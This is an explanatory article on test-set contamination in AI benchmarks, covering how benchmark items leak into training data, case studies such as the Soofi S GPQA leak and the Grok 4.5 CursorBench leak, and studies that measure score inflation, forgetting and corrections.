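# Test-set contamination: when benchmark items leak into training data

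## What is test-set contamination, and how does it happen?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Each problem, together with its answer, is an item. Test-set contamination occurs when a model's training data includes some of these items or close copies of them. Part of the model's score may then come from recall, so the score can overstate how well the model handles problems it has not seen. Contamination is older than language models, but it is harder to avoid with them because developers train them on large parts of the public web, which contains most benchmarks.

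### Why test items have to be new

A machine learning system learns by adjusting its parameters, a large set of internal numbers, until its outputs fit a set of training examples. A good fit is weak evidence that the system will work on new examples, because a program that stored every training example and looked up the answer would fit them perfectly but fail on new ones. Developers therefore set some examples aside, train the model on the rest, and score it on the ones they held out.

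A benchmark works for the same reason an opinion poll does. Suppose a model would correctly answer 60% of all problems of some kind. If a researcher draws 200 of them at random, and the model's parameters do not depend on which 200 were drawn, the score will be 60% on average, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A larger sample makes the error smaller.

Contamination breaks the assumption that the model's parameters do not depend on which problems were drawn for the test. If the 200 problems were in the training data, the model's performance on them is no longer typical of its performance on similar problems, and the score tends to be too high. A longer test does not help, because a leaked benchmark with 2,000 items only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

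### Leakage in machine learning

Contamination is one form of leakage, which is any use in training of information that would not be available when the model is really used. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorted leakage into eight types, some of them textbook errors and some of them open research problems. Four kinds come up again and again:

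- **Duplicates across the split.** A hospital database holds the same scan twice. One copy lands in the training set and the other in the test set, where the model only has to recognise it. Different images of the same patient cause a milder form of the trouble if the claim is about new patients.
- **Processing the data before splitting it.** A researcher fills gaps in a table with averages taken over all the rows and only then sets the test rows aside. The training rows now carry traces of the test rows.
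- **Features that reveal the answer.** One study of hypertension used, as an input for predicting the disease, whether the patient took drugs against it.
- **Future data used to predict the past.** A model that learned from the records of 2015 to 2020 has the benefit of hindsight when researchers test it on the events of 2010.

These mistakes are common in published science. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews, from 17 fields, in which researchers documented errors in their own field's use of machine learning. The errors affected 294 papers, and every field had cases of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan treat 294 as a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews checked only the text of papers, not the code. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, covering 648 affected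 papers. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had errors.

To find out whether such errors changed any conclusions, Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that complex machine learning models far outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They found 124 papers, 12 of which predicted civil war, split their data into training and test sets, and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and they were the only four that claimed complex models performed better. One filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a dataset with values filled in, and the last used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs.

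When the comparisons were rerun with the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three cases. In the fourth, their lead in AUC (the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace) fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had affected the simple models too, but the complex ones gained more from it because they were better able to fit accidental patterns. Benchmarks are mainly used to compare models, so a leak that helps one model more than another can change which of them appears to be better.

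### How benchmark items reach a language model

The civil-war researchers split a single dataset themselves, so anyone with their code could trace the mistake. Nobody splits the data this way for a language model. The developer collects trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from the same web where benchmark items are published, so training and test data stay separate only if the developer finds those items and removes them. Outsiders can rarely check whether this was done. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, noted that most models came with no public statistics on overlap and that third parties could not measure it directly without access to the training data.

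Benchmark items can enter training data at several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text gathered mostly from the web. That text may include the benchmark's own files, papers that quote sample items, and forum threads where people work through solutions. Coding benchmarks are especially exposed. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model must fix real bugs in open-source software. The reference solution for each task, called the gold patch, is the code change a human programmer made in a public repository, and many AI developers train on those repositories. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every frontier model the company tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the gold patch or specifics of the problem statement word for word.

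Post-training comes later, when developers tune the model on chosen examples or reward it for good answers. The examples are often questions with answers, and some derive from benchmarks. In *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) considered direct tuning on benchmark data relatively uncommon in industry, though academics do it on purpose to create contaminated models for experiments. The survey also covers contamination after a model's release, when users may enter benchmark items in conversations that the developer later uses for training.

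Leaked material can also take different forms. An exact copy reproduces the benchmark item word for word, with or without the answer. Cheng and colleagues treat these as separate cases, which makes sense because a question alone gives a model less to recall than a question with its solution. A rephrased copy keeps the content but changes the wording, so simple text matching can miss it. Translation is an extreme case. The survey cites work in which training on translated test sets raised scores on the English originals. Finally, a solution may leak without its question, as when a repository contains the repaired code but not the task description that a benchmark later built around it. How much a leak helps a model depends partly on how often the material appears in the training data.

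### Two leaks from July 2026

Soofi S is an open German–English language model that a German research consortium released in July 2026. It briefly had a strong score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its training data included a small dataset called QA-base, which was supposed to contain paraphrases, in both languages, of the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks. Using such data is ordinary, and Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, pointed to similar benchmark-derived data in the recipes of two other open models, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. But QA-base also contained paraphrased items from the GPQA test, along with German machine translations of them.

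GPQA entered the training data because the consortium's software selected data by the name "train". GPQA has no training portion, but all of its items were published as a single block, which the hosting site Hugging Face names "train" by default. A later audit found that three more test-only benchmarks had entered the training data in the same way, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

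Outsiders noticed the leak when they read the published dataset. Nothing in the training run had revealed it. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data pool for the second phase of pretraining, and the GPQA Diamond score climbed gradually over that phase from 32.3 to 43.4. That rise of 11.1 points did not look odd next to rises of 18.3 on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

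It is hard to say how much the leak inflated the score, but Nemotron 3 Nano offers a useful comparison because it has the same architecture as Soofi S and different training data. At launch, Soofi S led it by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), but by only 1.1 points on the MMLU science and mathematics questions. This suggests that the leak accounts for much of the GPQA lead but does not prove it, because the gaps between the two models vary widely across benchmarks. The consortium withdrew its GPQA results and recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison. Droste and colleagues state that the other rankings did not change.

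The second case involved CursorBench, a private benchmark that Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, uses to test models. Epoch AI says its tasks come from real sessions in the editor and span several files. Cursor's engineers supply the tasks. According to a Cursor researcher quoted in *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), they record the questions they actually ask a model and the code changes they then submit as answers. Taking tasks from an internal codebase should reduce the risk of contamination, since the code is not on the public web.

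It offers less protection when the company trains a model of its own. Cursor developed Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, and a footnote to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase. Cursor wrote that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, called the exact impact unclear, and left the score out. The snapshot probably leaked solutions without questions, since it would contain the engineers' finished changes for any task older than itself but not necessarily the requests that prompted them. Even on newer tasks, training on the code might help the model find the relevant code and match the engineers' style, and a count of leaked items would miss that advantage. Cursor removed the snapshot from the data for future models and, according to its changelog, later added new problems in version 4.0 of the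 benchmark.

A model can also come across an answer during the test itself. This is a different fault, because the model's training data may have been clean. It can happen when a benchmark lets the model search the web and the answers are online. BrowseComp, for example, has models search for facts that are hard to find. The tester can block the pages that contain the answers and rerun the affected items, which is far cheaper than training a new model. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 after better checks flagged 11 unintended solutions. With the leaks removed, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the multi-agent version's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

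### How large the inflation can be

Inflation is the difference between the score a model gets and the score it would have got without the leak. A short formula shows what it depends on. Let *c* be the share of a benchmark's items that leaked, *a* the model's score on items it has not seen, and *b* its score on the leaked ones. The observed score is the weighted average of the two:

observed score = (1 − *c*)*a* + *cb*

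Without the leak the model would have scored *a* throughout. Subtracting *a* leaves the inflation:

inflation = *c*(*b* − *a*)

If a model scores 60% on unseen items and 90% on leaked ones, and 20% of the items leaked, its observed score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66%, which is 6 points too high. It would outrank an uncontaminated model that scores 64%.

No model can score above 100% on the leaked items, so *b* is at most 1 and the inflation is at most *c*(1 − *a*). In the example, that limit is 0.2 × 40, or 8 points. A weak model's score can therefore be inflated more than a strong one's. At a true score of 95%, leaking the entire benchmark could add at most 5 points, though at that level 5 points may be more than the gap between the leading models.

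Readers see the observed score, *s*, but not *a*. Setting *b* to 1 in the first formula and solving for *a* shows that the inflation is at most *c*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *c*). If the observed score is 66% and 20% of the items leaked, the inflation is at most 8.5 points, so the true score is at least 57.5%.

The formula assumes that the leaked items are no easier or harder than the rest. They may well be easier, if people post and discuss simple problems more often. The model would then have done better on them even without the leak, and the gap between *b* and *a* would exaggerate the leak's effect. The formula also assumes that the leak doesn't change the score on the other items, which is doubtful if the model learns the format of the test from the leaked ones.

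The most important number to know is *c*. For Soofi S it was probably close to 1, since the software took in the GPQA test set as if it were training data. The observed score of 43.4 is then *b*, and *a* is unknown. If the second phase of training had otherwise left the model's knowledge of science unchanged, *a* would be 32.3 and the inflation 11.1 points. Any real improvement would make the inflation smaller. For Grok 4.5 on CursorBench, Cursor has published neither *c* nor *b*.

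## Do models do worse on problems they cannot have seen?

Nobody knows what a model would have scored on a contaminated benchmark without the leak. Researchers estimate this by testing the model on problems written too late to be in its training data. Some use a source that regularly publishes new problems, and compare the model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date after which little or no new text entered its training data. Others write a new test to match an old one. In 2023 and 2024, researchers using each method found that some models scored clearly lower on the new problems. Results for newer models are mixed, and researchers have since learned that many other things can cause a drop in scores or hide a leak.

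### Before and after the training cutoff

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the engineer Horace He tested it on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. It solved 10 of 10 problems from before 2021 and 0 of 10 recent ones. Ten successes spread at random over the twenty problems would all fall on the older ones only once in 184,756 times, so chance cannot explain the result. He wrote that it "strongly points to contamination". But the recent problems might also have been harder, despite being rated as easy.

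Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, followed this up on a much larger scale. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both had cutoffs in September 2021, which left 6,738 earlier Codeforces problems and 1,378 later ones. For each problem the team recorded its difficulty rating and its "GitHub presence", a count of how often its name or ID appeared in public code on GitHub. They used this count as a rough measure of how widely the problem had spread online. Then they fitted a regression of this form:

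share of tests passed ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × after cutoff

The multiplication allows difficulty and GitHub presence to have different effects in the two periods. Before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub presence raised the odds that GPT-4's program passed a test by 4.5% (odds ratio 1.045, 95% confidence interval 1.039 to 1.051). After the cutoff, the odds ratio was 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014), which means no effect. The earlier effect is small, about one percentage point per unit at a pass rate of 50%. But its disappearance is evidence against the explanation that widely shared problems are just easier than their ratings suggest, because GPT-4 should then have kept doing better on them after the cutoff.

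Other results were less clear. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the odds ratio fell only from 1.025 to 1.014, and the confidence intervals overlap. A problem's presence on GitHub also made no difference to whether the models could reproduce its title from its ID, although one might expect it to if they had memorised the problems. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because the regression treats each test of a program as an independent trial, when a program that passes one test will often pass the rest.

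The team repeated the exercise on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. Neither model solved any of the 70 or so puzzles published after the cutoff. This is consistent with contamination, but those puzzles may also have been too hard for these models.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on coding problems month by month. The benchmark then held 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, nearly all from two contest sites, LeetCode and AtCoder. One DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, the month DeepSeek's models came out. GPT-4o's scores dropped around its stated training cutoff in the autumn of 2023. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

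The later problems were probably not just harder. Scores on AtCoder stayed fairly steady over the same months, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 showed no sharp change. GPT-4 Turbo is a particularly good control because its cutoff was April 2023, so it should not have seen any of the problems. A jump in difficulty should therefore have lowered its score too.

*Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 721 LeetCode problems in four programming languages. In Java, the model solved 52.0% of problems published before its training cutoff and 32.8% of those published after. In Scala, its pass rate fell from 35.8% to 21.6%, while in Haskell and OCaml it was low throughout and changed little. LeetCode does not support Haskell or OCaml, so the training data probably contained few solutions in either. The problems were the same in every language, so if the later ones were harder,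 all four pass rates should have fallen.

The size of those drops warrants some caution. Lang and colleagues report no adjustment for difficulty, and both of their Scala figures are below the 38.8% they give for Scala overall, which is possible only if GPT-4o did better in the periods between them.

### What else can cause a drop, or hide a leak

A model may do worse on later questions even if nothing leaked and the questions are no harder. Its training data includes a good deal of information about the months just before its cutoff, and that information goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed this with forecasting questions in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They scored five leading models only on questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no answer could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better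 on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a leak. When Zhang and Stadie scored all five models over the same short period, the gaps nearly disappeared.

They also proved that collecting more questions does not help. Scores on questions from before the cutoff measure only how well the model did with whatever leaked information it had. Without that information, it might have done just as well, or as badly as the scoring rule allows, and before-and-after scores alone cannot narrow that range.

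One remedy is to compare the model with others that have different cutoffs:

drop due to leak = (model − controls) before cutoff − (model − controls) after cutoff

Suppose a model scores 50% on problems from before its cutoff and 35% on later ones, while the controls fall from 80% to 74% on the same problems. The model drops 15 points and the controls drop 6, so a leak may account for the 9-point difference. This assumes that the model and the controls would have lost the same number of points without a leak.

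Zhang and Stadie applied the method to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, with models from 2025 as controls. The controls' training data may include all of the problems, but this doesn't bias the comparison if it includes those from both before and after the older model's cutoff. Relative to the controls, GPT-4o's score dropped by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither score dropped significantly at the other model's cutoff. A change in the problems would have affected both models on the same date, so these drops at different dates are stronger evidence of contamination than the original month-by-month scores.

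Uncertainty about a model's training cutoff tends to hide leaks. Developers publish only approximate cutoff dates, and OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. If a model's training data included some of the supposedly unseen problems, its scores on post-cutoff problems are inflated too, and the gap between its scores on older and newer problems shrinks.

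The wording of the questions also matters. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The team then blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. These models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on abstracts from after the cutoff. Differences that small could be noise, but three older models dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points on a similar test.

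Earlier researchers had found a drop in scores on LiveCodeBench, but it also disappeared when an AI model rewrote the problems. So a steady score does not prove that the source material was missing from the training data. The model may have trained on it without scoring higher on the rewritten problems.

### Results for newer models

The results published in 2026 are mixed, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to repair 534 Linux kernel crashes. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better on bugs that developers had fixed before the models' shared cutoff of January 2025.

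The paper's headline figure, an advantage of up to 25% on older bugs, is relative. In ten attempts, Gemini produced at least one patch equivalent to the developers' own for 33.0% of the older bugs and 26.3% of the newer ones. With about 218 older and 316 newer bugs, the standard error of that 6.7-point gap is around 4 points, so the gap could be chance. Both models did worse on the newer bugs, but this adds little evidence of contamination because they had the same cutoff and were tested on the same bugs. If the newer bugs were harder, both scores would have fallen.

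Other tests found no consistent drop. In *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions whose sources appeared after the models' training cutoffs as on earlier questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 17 points higher on the later questions. Those questions must have been easier for it, and a difference that large could hide a considerable leak.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can rediscover published scientific findings. Agents running on GPT-5 and o4-mini did not consistently do better on older findings once the researchers separated easy, medium and hard tasks. But with only 40 tasks, the benchmark could have revealed only a large effect.

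| Source | Measure | Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Linux crashes fixed (%) | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 72.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | Linux crashes fixed (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.9 | 61.8 |
| *ORQA* | Accuracy (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6 | 76.5 |
| *ORQA* | Accuracy (%) | GPT-5.2 | 51.0 | 72.6 |
| *FIRE-Bench* | Score on medium tasks | GPT-5 | 38.6 | 31.7 |
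| *FIRE-Bench* | Score on hard tasks | GPT-5 | 18.2 | 22.5 |

*InteractBench* (2026), like LiveCodeBench, uses competitive programming problems. The scores of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro changed only gradually with the problems' release year. But each point on the published curves is an average over all problems from a given year onwards, which would smooth out a sudden drop.

The clearest sign of a leak in a recent model comes from GPT-5.5's forecasts, where the leaked material would be news of the outcomes, not the benchmark's questions. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers with forecasts that two related OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage, measured in squared forecasting error, fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

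Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and changes at dates with no cutoff were as large as 0.048. A second comparison, with models from other companies, found a drop of 0.034 that was not statistically significant. Those models may have been trained on the same outcomes, which would make the difference look smaller. The comparison also found no significant drop for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.1 or Kimi K2.6, though it could have missed moderate effects.

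### Writing a new test to match an old one

Researchers who write a new test, unlike those who compare problems by date, can try to make it as hard as the old one, but this is difficult to get right. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new version.

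Recht and colleagues concluded that the lower scores came from slightly harder images in the new test, not from leaked items or years of tuning models against the old test. Models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, and each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new. If models had improved by fitting the old test, their gains should have been smaller on the new one.

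*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a test that a team at the data company Scale AI carefully matched to GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems from 2021. Human writers, without help from language models, produced 2,108 problems with a similar spread of solution lengths. Reviewers rejected about a third. From the rest, the team chose 1,205 whose answers were similar in size to those in GSM8k.

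They then checked the match in three ways. Nineteen people tried to spot the one GSM1k problem in a set of five and succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, against 20% for guessing, a difference of 1.6 standard errors. In a 15-minute trial, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new test was if anything slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k, did about equally well on both tests. Models that old solve very few such problems, though, so this check would have caught only a large mismatch.

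The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and the Mistral models did worse on the new test, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

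To find out whether leaked items explained the drops, the team measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8k test, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. For a text of *c* characters, divided into tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the measure is

(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Models that assigned the test a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the link was modest. Zhang, Da and colleagues report it as 0.36, which they call *r*² in some places and a rank correlation in another. They also report a Kendall's τ of 0.29, which fits a rank correlation of 0.36 better than an *r*² of 0.36.

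There were exceptions in both directions. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral-based model, had one of the largest drops but did not assign the test text an especially high probability. The Llemma models did, and their developers had found a few GSM8k items in the training data, but their scores hardly dropped. A drop on GSM1k is therefore evidence that a model is fitted too closely to GSM8k, which can happen without contamination. For example, its developers may have trained it on similar problems or picked the version that scored best on GSM8k.

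Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models' scores did not drop. The developers may have been more careful to remove test items from the training data, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers think the second is more likely, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

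This is plausible, and it means that the lack of a drop says little about whether GSM8k was in a leading model's training data. A strong model has little room to gain from a leak, and small gains disappear in the noise. GSM8k's test set has 1,319 items, so for a model with 90% accuracy the gap between the two tests has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,205 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,319)

or about 1.2 points. The gap would have to exceed roughly 2.3 points to stand out from chance. If a fifth of GSM8k had leaked to such a model and it answered every leaked item correctly, its score would be only 2 points too high. To measure effects like this, researchers need experiments in which they insert test items into the training data themselves.

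Scale AI kept GSM1k private at first so that it would not leak too, and promised to release it by June 2025. It retired *Math*, the leaderboard that used the test, in January 2025. The problems are now public on Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*, and apparently have been since about March 2025. Models trained since then may have seen them, so GSM1k is no longer a reliable source of unseen problems.

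## When does seeing an item in training raise the score?

A developer who finds a benchmark item in the training data still doesn't know whether it changed the score. The effect of training on the item may not have lasted, or the model might have solved it anyway. Comparing scores on leaked and unleaked items can mislead, because the leaked ones may be easier. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting a random selection of items into the training data themselves and holding out the rest. The two groups are then equally hard on average, and any difference in score beyond chance comes from the insertion.

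### Counting exposures

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages. They took questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and kept 10,000 out of training. They inserted the others, with the correct answers, at random points in the training text, repeating each one between 4 and 144 times. They also removed near-duplicate questions, since a model could otherwise have learned the answer to a held-out question from a similar one in training.

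The effect of a few exposures depends on how much other text the model sees. Researchers often compare that amount with the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 language model. Under this rule, a model makes the best use of a fixed computing budget with about 20 training tokens per parameter. For a model with 774 million parameters, that is about 15.5 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by models trained on the Chinchilla amount.

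| Parameters | Held out | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22 | 48.14 | 56.92 | 96.45 |
| 350 million | 44.72 | 55.69 | 69.90 | 95.50 |
| 774 million | 49.16 | 64.76 | 81.30 | 96.05 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.06 | 67.61 | 82.32 | 95.40 |

Four exposures raised the 774-million-parameter model's accuracy by 15.6 points, from 49.16% to 64.76%. Four copies of 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.013% of its training text. If a fifth of a benchmark leaked in this way, the overall score would rise by about 3 points (0.2 × 15.6, using the inflation formula *c*(*b* − *a*)). Bordt and colleagues estimate that one exposure could add as much as 3 points on the leaked questions. In their preliminary runs, a single exposure often added one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

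### Forgetting

Training on more text weakens the effect. When the 124-million-parameter model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text and saw questions 12 times, it scored 18 points higher on them than on held-out questions. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the team could no longer detect a difference.

To find out why, they inserted all the questions during one early stretch of training and then continued with fresh text. The model still did better on the inserted questions after one more Chinchilla amount of text, but after five the advantage was gone, even for questions it had seen 144 times. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using fresh text, some of the effect remained. Questions spread evenly through training had a larger effect than those concentrated near the beginning or the end.

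The team also tested OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They inserted four copies of each question from four benchmarks into the training data of a partly trained version, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training time, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points. A smaller version, OLMo-1B, lost its gain in much the same way but after only about a sixth as much text, in line with its size.

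Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If λ is the strength of the decay and γᵢ is the learning rate (the size of the update) at step *i*, the fraction of an earlier update that remains in the parameters is

remaining fraction = ∏ (1 − γᵢλ)

where the product runs over all later steps. In the experiments, models forgot the inserted questions faster than this fraction shrank. Bordt and colleagues therefore use it as a cautious estimate for models they could not afford to train. They conclude that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. Forgetting could also help explain why the leading models showed little drop on GSM1k, even if GSM8k was in their training data.

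### Why a leak can be potent or negligible

Earlier experiments had found that scores rise with model size and with the number of copies of a benchmark in the training data, which seemed to contradict the finding that the effect of a leak can fade to nothing. In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain both results by a model's capacity to memorise and its incentive to do so. They define capacity as the number of parameters, and incentive as how much the model can reduce its training error by memorising the test, relative to everything else it could learn. They call the test's share of the training text the dose. Ten copies of a benchmark in ten billion tokens are a much larger dose than ten copies in a trillion.

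Results from Hubble, a set of open models with up to 8 billion parameters, fit this account. Hubble's developers trained the models in pairs, inserting test items into the training data of only one model in each pair. Zhang and Stadie found that a few copies of a test item had a stronger effect on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens than on one trained on 500 billion. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens showed large effects only when items appeared many times. Timing also matters, since Bordt and colleagues found that the same number of exposures can have different effects depending on when they occur.

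### Written answers

To choose the right option in a multiple-choice test, a model only has to assign it a slightly higher probability than the others. Reciting a memorised solution is harder, because one wrong token can make the rest wrong. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this with MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems that require written answers. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, which included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set.

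With up to 10 copies, the models did about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum. The jump came entirely from memorisation. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, every model they tested scored close to zero. Fewer exposures had been enough to raise scores on multiple-choice questions, where four added 11 points to the score of Bordt's 350-million-parameter model.

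The leaks in this experiment were much larger than accidental leaks usually are. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest model's. But after training on even one copy, almost every model gave the reference solutions a higher probability than the team's projections suggest it could ever reach with clean training. So a model can show strong signs of having seen a test without scoring any higher on it.

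The effect of contamination on the score also depends on the temperature used to generate answers. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, while at higher temperatures it sometimes picks others. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Accuracy fell most on problems with long solutions. If a model has a 99% chance of picking each memorised token, it will recite a 100-token solution correctly about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution about 2% of the time. The real probabilities vary from token to token, but the pattern was similar. For the largest model with 316 copies in its training data, the higher temperature reduced accuracy by about 45% on short solutions and to almost zero on 400-token solutions.

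Later training can also weaken a model's memory of test items. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, which is a legitimate way to prepare for the test. Afterward, models that had seen fewer than 10 copies assigned higher probability to the test solutions, while those that had seen more assigned lower probability. The heavily contaminated models had mostly become better at new problems, but the effect of forgetting the test solutions outweighed this improvement. A drop in score after fine-tuning may therefore mean that a model is forgetting leaked test items.

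### Measuring recall alone

A model can normally answer a leaked question either by remembering the answer or by working it out. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) made the answers arbitrary so that they could not be worked out. Each of its 2,048 database or Python tasks had a unique key and four possible values, and nothing in the task revealed which value belonged to the key. A model that had not seen the answer could only guess, with a 25% chance of being right.

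For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of added parameters), one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Each answer appeared 32 times in each of two formats. Singh could then test every task with an adapter that had been trained on its answer and one that had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 points. Both extremes were on database tasks, the smallest gain with Mistral 7B and the largest with Gemma 4 31B. If the models guessed whenever they had not memorized an answer, they had memorized between 4% and 14% of the answers.

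The gains persisted when Singh reworded the tasks (3.21 to 10.31 points) and when he renamed the data fields (2.80 to 5.60 points). This does not conflict with the MATH results, because rewording a MATH problem changes the text that the model memorised, whereas Singh's reworded tasks kept the same keys and answers. The size of the gains is a poor guide to ordinary leaks, because it depends on the sampling temperature and on how strongly Singh applied the adapters.

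### Correcting a score with planted items

Developers could use planted items to correct their own scores. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose inserting some test items a known number of times and keeping others out. After training, the developer measures the probability the model assigns to each item's text. Because the developer knows which items it planted, it can use these results to work out how to convert that measure into the probability that any other item leaked.

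For each item *i* in a test of *n* items, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that it leaked, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. A second estimate, *q*ᵢ, is the chance that the model would have been right without a leak. Wei and colleagues base it on how another language model does on the item. The corrected score is

(1/*n*) Σ [*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*y*ᵢ]

Suppose the model answers an item correctly, but there is a 90% chance that the item leaked and a 40% chance that the model would have solved it without the leak. The item then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a correct answer.

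The Hubble pairs made it possible to test the method, because the clean model in each pair shows what the score should have been. Wei and colleagues simulated MMLU tests in which 30% of the items had leaked:

| Copies of each leaked item | Typical error, uncorrected (points) | Typical error, corrected (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 1.8 |

The correction did not help with items leaked only once, which are hard to detect from the model's probabilities, but those leaks caused little error. When the heavily leaked items were also the most difficult, the correction only reduced the error from 29.2 points to 15.4.

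A simpler version of the method, which gives less weight to items that probably leaked, needed only about 10 planted examples. Planted Wikipedia passages often worked nearly as well as items from the benchmark itself. But the simulations covered only exact copies, and the method depends on developers agreeing to plant the items before training.

### Leaked items and ordinary practice

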